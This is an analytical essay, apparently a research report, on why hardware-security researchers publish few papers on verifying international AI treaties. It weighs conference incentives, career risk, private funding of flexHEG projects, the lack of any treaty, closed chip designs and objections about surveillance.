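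None of these surveys asked about AI treaties or arms control. Governments can treat verification as a matter of national security, and American defence and energy agencies paid for much of the nuclear research. Whether a treaty project attracts suspicion or money may therefore depend on the government in power.

The hardware-security community does not seem to have shunned the few academics who have worked on AI governance. Four of them helped choose the papers for HOST or CHES in 2026. However, they had strong records in ordinary hardware security, and the organisers may have chosen some of them before their governance work appeared. Their experience is evidence against a severe penalty for established researchers, but it is little evidence of how newcomers would be treated.

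### An illustration: two doctoral students

The numbers in this example are invented. Ana and Ben each spend one year on courses, three years on research, and a fifth year resubmitting papers and applying for jobs. They can submit each finished paper up to twice to conferences that CSRankings counts.

Ana tries to break six chips, spending six months on each. Two attempts fail, so she finishes four attack papers. Her group is experienced, and each submission has a 30% chance of acceptance, well above the average at the top conferences. The chance that a given paper gets in is therefore

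1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

Ben spends all three years on a sealed device that monitors a data centre for a treaty verifier. Reviewers find the subject unfamiliar, so each submission has only a 20% chance of acceptance. If he can submit the paper twice, its overall chance of acceptance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. He could instead split the work into separate papers on the protocol, the prototype and an attempt to break the prototype.

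| Plan | Finished papers | Chance of at least one acceptance | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's short attacks | 4 | 94% | 70% |
| Ben's single design paper | 1 | 36% | 0% |
| Ben's design as three papers | 3 | 74% | 30% |

Even if reviewers treated Ben's single paper as they treat Ana's, his chance would rise only to 51%. It would be higher still if he instead split the project into separate papers, even with sceptical reviewers. In this example, a long project is risky mainly because everything depends on one paper, so a long project on an ordinary subject would carry much of the same risk.

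The calculation assumes that reviewers decide on each paper independently. If they objected to the treaty setting, they might reject all three of Ben's papers for that reason, or refuse to judge the protocol without the prototype. Ben could reduce this risk by making one paper useful outside treaties, for example by testing an enclosure that banks could also buy.

The table also gives every accepted paper equal weight. Amato and colleagues note that doctoral students in some areas of computing publish only two or three papers in total, while those in other areas publish several a year. A hiring committee that followed CRA's 2015 advice and read only each candidate's best work might prefer Ben's device to any of Ana's attacks. But if Ben's paper isn't out yet, the committee can judge his work only from his thesis and his supervisor's account.

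The timing of decisions makes this worse. USENIX's first-round decisions for 2027 were due on 3 December, around when many American departments collect job applications. Ben could easily apply before he knew whether his main paper had been accepted.

A postdoc would give Ben more time. Amato and colleagues report that 33% of new assistant professors in computing in 2024 had done a postdoc, up from 15% in 2018, while the share hired straight from a doctorate fell from 38% to 30%. They attribute the change partly to a shortage of faculty jobs, so he would also face more competition.

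### The same project at different career stages

A student has the least time to recover from a failed project, but may not want an academic job. Tobisch, for example, went into industry after his doctorate on the bunker project. A student who hopes to work at a policy institute or an AI-safety group might even benefit from a treaty project, because those employers want people who understand both hardware security and policy.

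An untenured professor can run several projects at once and so doesn't have to rely on one device. Finding people to judge the work may be harder. Amato and colleagues recommend that promotion cases include four or five letters from outside experts. Few academics have published on AI treaty verification, and many of those have worked together, so a candidate could struggle to find independent experts. A sensible candidate would also publish on a recognised technique, such as tamper detection, so that specialists in that technique could write the letters. Accepting some letters from government and industry laboratories, as CRA advises, would also help.

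Tenured professors risk much less, since a failed project might delay a promotion or grant but wouldn't normally cost them their job. However, doctoral students do much of the work in a typical laboratory, and their supervisor's tenure doesn't protect them. A responsible professor might want a student to publish something conventional first, or might offer the treaty work only as part of a larger project. The risk to students' careers can therefore discourage treaty research even when the professor's own job is secure.

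### Security academics who worked on policy

Policy work has helped make some security researchers famous. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, became the first chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission in 2011 and later worked in the White House as deputy chief technology officer. He already had tenure, so his case is weak evidence about the risk to younger researchers.

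J. Alex Halderman started earlier in his career, as a doctoral student. In 2006, he worked with Felten and Ariel Feldman to show that an attacker could install vote-stealing software on a Diebold voting machine. He later became a professor at the University of Michigan, and testified to the US Senate about election security in 2017.

These examples show that researchers can combine policy work with a hardware-security career, but not how often this succeeds. Researchers who did policy work and then failed to get tenure are much harder to find, because few people write about them.

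Halderman's early work also had an advantage over a treaty design because he attacked a machine that Americans already voted on. Other security researchers could recognise the result as an ordinary attack, and officials had an immediate reason to care.

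## What else could explain the shortage?

Researchers might write few treaty verification papers even if every programme committee welcomed them. The subject is young and has had little funding, and no treaty yet depends on it. Chip makers keep their designs secret, and some security researchers may think the approach won't work.

### Is the subject too new?

If papers are scarce because the field is new, surveys and designs on paper should come first, working hardware should follow some years later, and the number of papers should be growing.

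Detailed proposals began with Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper on checking training runs, and most of the work came later. The basic idea is a little older. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended secure hardware for machine learning and more precise measurement of computing, and had an appendix on arms control.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Shavit proposes tracking chips and re-running parts of declared training runs |
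| August 2024 | Hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers meet to discuss a research agenda |
| November 2024 | Donors fund flexHEG projects, and a team demonstrates an early prototype |
| May–July 2025 | The workshop agenda and the RAND and Oxford reports appear |
| February 2026 | Monfared and colleagues release their GPU probes |
| May 2026 | More than 100 people attend a workshop on AI verification alongside IEEE S&P |
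| 2026 | ICML publishes the gateway design by Cankaya and colleagues |

Secure hardware takes more than three years to develop. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting article, cites a January 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a policy institute, that fully tamper-proof mechanisms for AI chips would take four to eight years to develop. The article forecasts another three to five years to replace the chips in major data centres. By the institute's estimate, a fully tamper-proof chip would not be finished before 2028, even if conferences were eager to publish work on it.

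The Princeton warhead researchers took four years to get from their first protocol in 2012 to an experiment with real neutrons. At that pace, researchers who started on AI in 2023 would have a comparable demonstration around 2027, though a design paper can appear well before that. Newness may also explain some of the missing attack papers. Anyone who set out to fool the GPU probes after February 2026 would have struggled to get the results through peer review by December.

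The field's newness fits the record well, but the record would look much the same after three years if reviewers or hiring committees were holding the field back. If CHES and HOST still have no treaty verification papers by about 2030, newness will no longer be a good explanation.

### Who has paid for the work?

Private donors account for most of the published grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), three donors expected to give $4.1 million to flexHEG research: $2.7 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn, $1 million from the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit concerned with AI risk), and $0.4 million from Blake Borgeson.

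| Recipient | Type | Recommended grant |
|---|---|---|
| Earendil (two projects) | Company | $1,342,000 |
| Amodo Design | Company | $1,229,000 |
| University of Southern California | University | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | Company | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | University | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | Universities | $233,000 |
| Mila | Research institute | $29,000 |
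| Center for AI Safety | Non-profit | $22,000 |

About three-quarters of the money was for companies, which have less reason than academics to publish. TamperSec's Jonathan Happel did co-write the paper on GPU fingerprinting. But *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* found little public information on how secure TamperSec's and Earendil's products are.

The smallest university grant went to the two universities where Monfared and colleagues work, and their preprint on GPU probes appeared about 15 months later. The fund's list doesn't connect the grant to the preprint, but the timing suggests that fairly modest sums can produce papers if they go to academics.

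Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, offered another $2 million to $10 million in its *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*. It invited prototypes, attempts to break them, and workshops. It gave priority to mechanisms that owners could add to existing chips. The policy institute IFP wants a three-year programme with about $30 million, and warns the government against funding "a disconnected collection of academic grants", which it expects to be slow and scattered. That may be good advice for building a device, but following it would add few papers.

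Public money seems scarcer. ARIA, a British government research agency, offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million in its *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026), and its *Scaling Trust FAQs Webinar 1* confirms that hardware security is eligible. But the programme aims to help AI agents deal with each other securely, so applicants would have to present a treaty project as something else.

Ordinary hardware security research can get funding from science agencies, defence agencies and chip firms. Without a total for their spending, nobody can say exactly how much less funding treaty verification has. The 2024 flexHEG round was larger than the $3.5 million that the US government committed to the Princeton warhead project. However, the Princeton money was for one project over five years, about as long as a doctorate, while the flexHEG donors split theirs among nine projects.

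A workshop in Berkeley gives some idea of how few people work on the subject. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and non-profits attended the two-day meeting, which the Future of Life Institute initiated. They mostly agreed that the first thing to build was a system in which the prover declares its computations and the verifier checks them using devices outside the chips. Cankaya calls the field "still tiny and bottlenecked by talent and funding", and lists cryptographers and hardware-security specialists among the people it needs. The post was also a recruitment appeal, so Cankaya had reason to stress the lack of talent and funding, but the published grants make the complaint believable.

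The May 2026 workshop was larger. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), by the AI-safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended. The workshop covered the auditing of AI companies as well as treaties, so the two attendance figures don't show that the treaty field is growing. The organisers held it beside IEEE S&P, which shows that they were trying to reach security academics where they already meet.

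### There is no treaty to verify

No agreement in force requires one state to let another check how it uses AI chips. If lack of demand explains the shortage, we would expect researchers to prefer related problems that already have customers.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the two countries would hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that they would use the dialogue to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

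Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Nine days later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in mid-December.

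Even a binding version of the Shenzhen agreement would create little demand for the devices in the census. A gateway can help show what a data centre computed, but not whether an officer made the decision to fire. An incident channel doesn't need chip inspections. A limit on training would need them, but neither government has announced one.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary commitment by companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI firms signed up to internal controls, audits and board oversight. They agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors might want trustworthy records of which models a company runs, but a company that chooses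 its own auditor is much less adversarial than a state trying to hide a training run.

Export controls offer a more immediate market than a treaty does, so a researcher can point to a likely customer for location checks but not for a treaty gateway. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that a House committee passed in March, which sets a deadline of one year after the bill becomes law. In November, Congress was considering including the Act in the annual defence bill.

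Companies have uses for verification too. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes it as technically feasible and commercially useful to prove which version of a model is running, and notes that Anthropic has promised a prototype. Of the ten works in the census, four are governance papers that could serve regulators or exporters, and only one is a treaty design. Weak demand for treaties would produce roughly this pattern, but ten works are too few to settle the question.

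The lack of verification may be keeping demand low. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying he could imagine full restraint only with "truly reliable verification". It also quotes Vice President JD Vance asking whether China would join an American pause. People at the Berkeley workshop disagreed about how much a working system would change leaders' minds, since governments currently seem to think the benefits of faster AI outweigh the risks.

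*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* puts the chance of a US–China treaty involving such hardware by 2030 at about 15%, or about 30% if tamper-evident hardware is available by 2029. These are largely intuitive guesses, and the gap doesn't show that building the hardware would double the odds. Governments already moving towards a treaty would be more likely to pay for the hardware, so its existence would partly be a sign of their interest.

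The absence of a treaty probably matters most when, unlike in the nuclear case, no government agency is paying for the research in advance.

### Closed chips and private work

If secrecy is the main obstacle, we would expect academics to study methods that operate outside AI chips rather than inside them. Much of the recent work does this, including the gateway and the GPU probes.

A company's help would matter for location checks. The prototype that Longview Philanthropy describes times a chip's replies, but it works only if the computer hosting the GPU can be trusted. If the GPU signed the replies itself, that weakness would be removed, but this would probably require NVIDIA's cooperation. Longview also wanted faster replies, because 5 milliseconds of unexplained delay in optical fibre could hide a move of about 500 kilometres, roughly the largest error Longview would accept.

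Chip makers may already know some of what academics are trying to find out. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm it. If Foster is right, at least one company has relevant knowledge that outsiders can't read or test.

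Governments may also be doing classified work, which would leave few public traces, so outsiders can't tell how much there is. But secrecy doesn't always prevent publication. Simmons, for example, published his treaty research while working at a nuclear-weapons laboratory.

Closed chip designs are a poor explanation for the shortage as a whole. A university could build a tamper-evident box or a network gateway without seeing NVIDIA's designs. Academics also regularly attack closed chips, and these attacks are often worth publishing partly because the designs are secret.

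### Do security researchers think it can't work?

Apart from the trade group, few people with relevant expertise have publicly argued that hardware governance is infeasible. If many researchers believed this, some would probably have published critical essays and papers that break the proposed mechanisms. The census contains no such attack. Researchers could still doubt the idea privately and choose other subjects without explaining why.

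The clearest technical doubts come from people who support the work. O'Gara and colleagues, most of whom work in or near hardware security, consider it an open problem to protect hardware from tampering by states. Longview concedes that a state willing to break the rules openly could probably tamper with the hardware successfully. Like Petrie and Aarne, it would focus on states that fear being caught, and it would back up the hardware with inspectors, cameras and rules against moving chips.

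Speakers at the May 2026 workshop offered other ways to reduce reliance on trusted chips. Shahin Tajik, who co-wrote the GPU-probing paper, presented methods of detecting tampering from the hardware's physical properties. Quintus Kilbourn of the company Flashbots discussed open-source hardware that outsiders could inspect more easily. In its account of the event, FAR.AI accepts that signed reports from chips in a hostile state's data centre are probably insufficient on their own, and suggests adding outside measurements such as power use. The design discussed in Berkeley does not require trusting either side's chips. Supporters have therefore accepted much of the technical objection and changed their designs to meet it.

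Objections to surveillance and remote control are harder to answer with engineering. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use hardware-enabled mechanisms to watch citizens and suppress legitimate activity, and they want strict limits on who may see the information and how it may be used. They also discuss chips that need a licence to operate, which would give the issuer considerable power over the chip's owner.

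Other supporters would limit what the hardware reveals. Longview argues that an export check needs to show only which country a chip is in. IFP wants the hardware to do its checks locally, without sending sensitive data to anyone, and wants independent experts to be able to inspect the design.

These protections would answer part of the objection, but IFP also wants authorised updates to be able to change the device's rules after installation. Even with the original design published, an owner wouldn't know what a later update might require. A buyer who worries about remote control would want to know who can approve updates and whether the owner can refuse them. For a treaty, both states might have to approve each update.

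### Which explanations would work without any bias at venues?

The newness of the field, a lack of money or a lack of demand could each produce the same shortage even if venues rewarded designs, because each could keep researchers from building a prototype to submit. Closed chips would mainly reduce the number of papers on mechanisms inside the chip, since researchers could still work on enclosures, gateways and power meters. Doubts about feasibility could produce the same shortage only if researchers mostly kept quiet about them, since those who tested their doubts would have attacks to publish.
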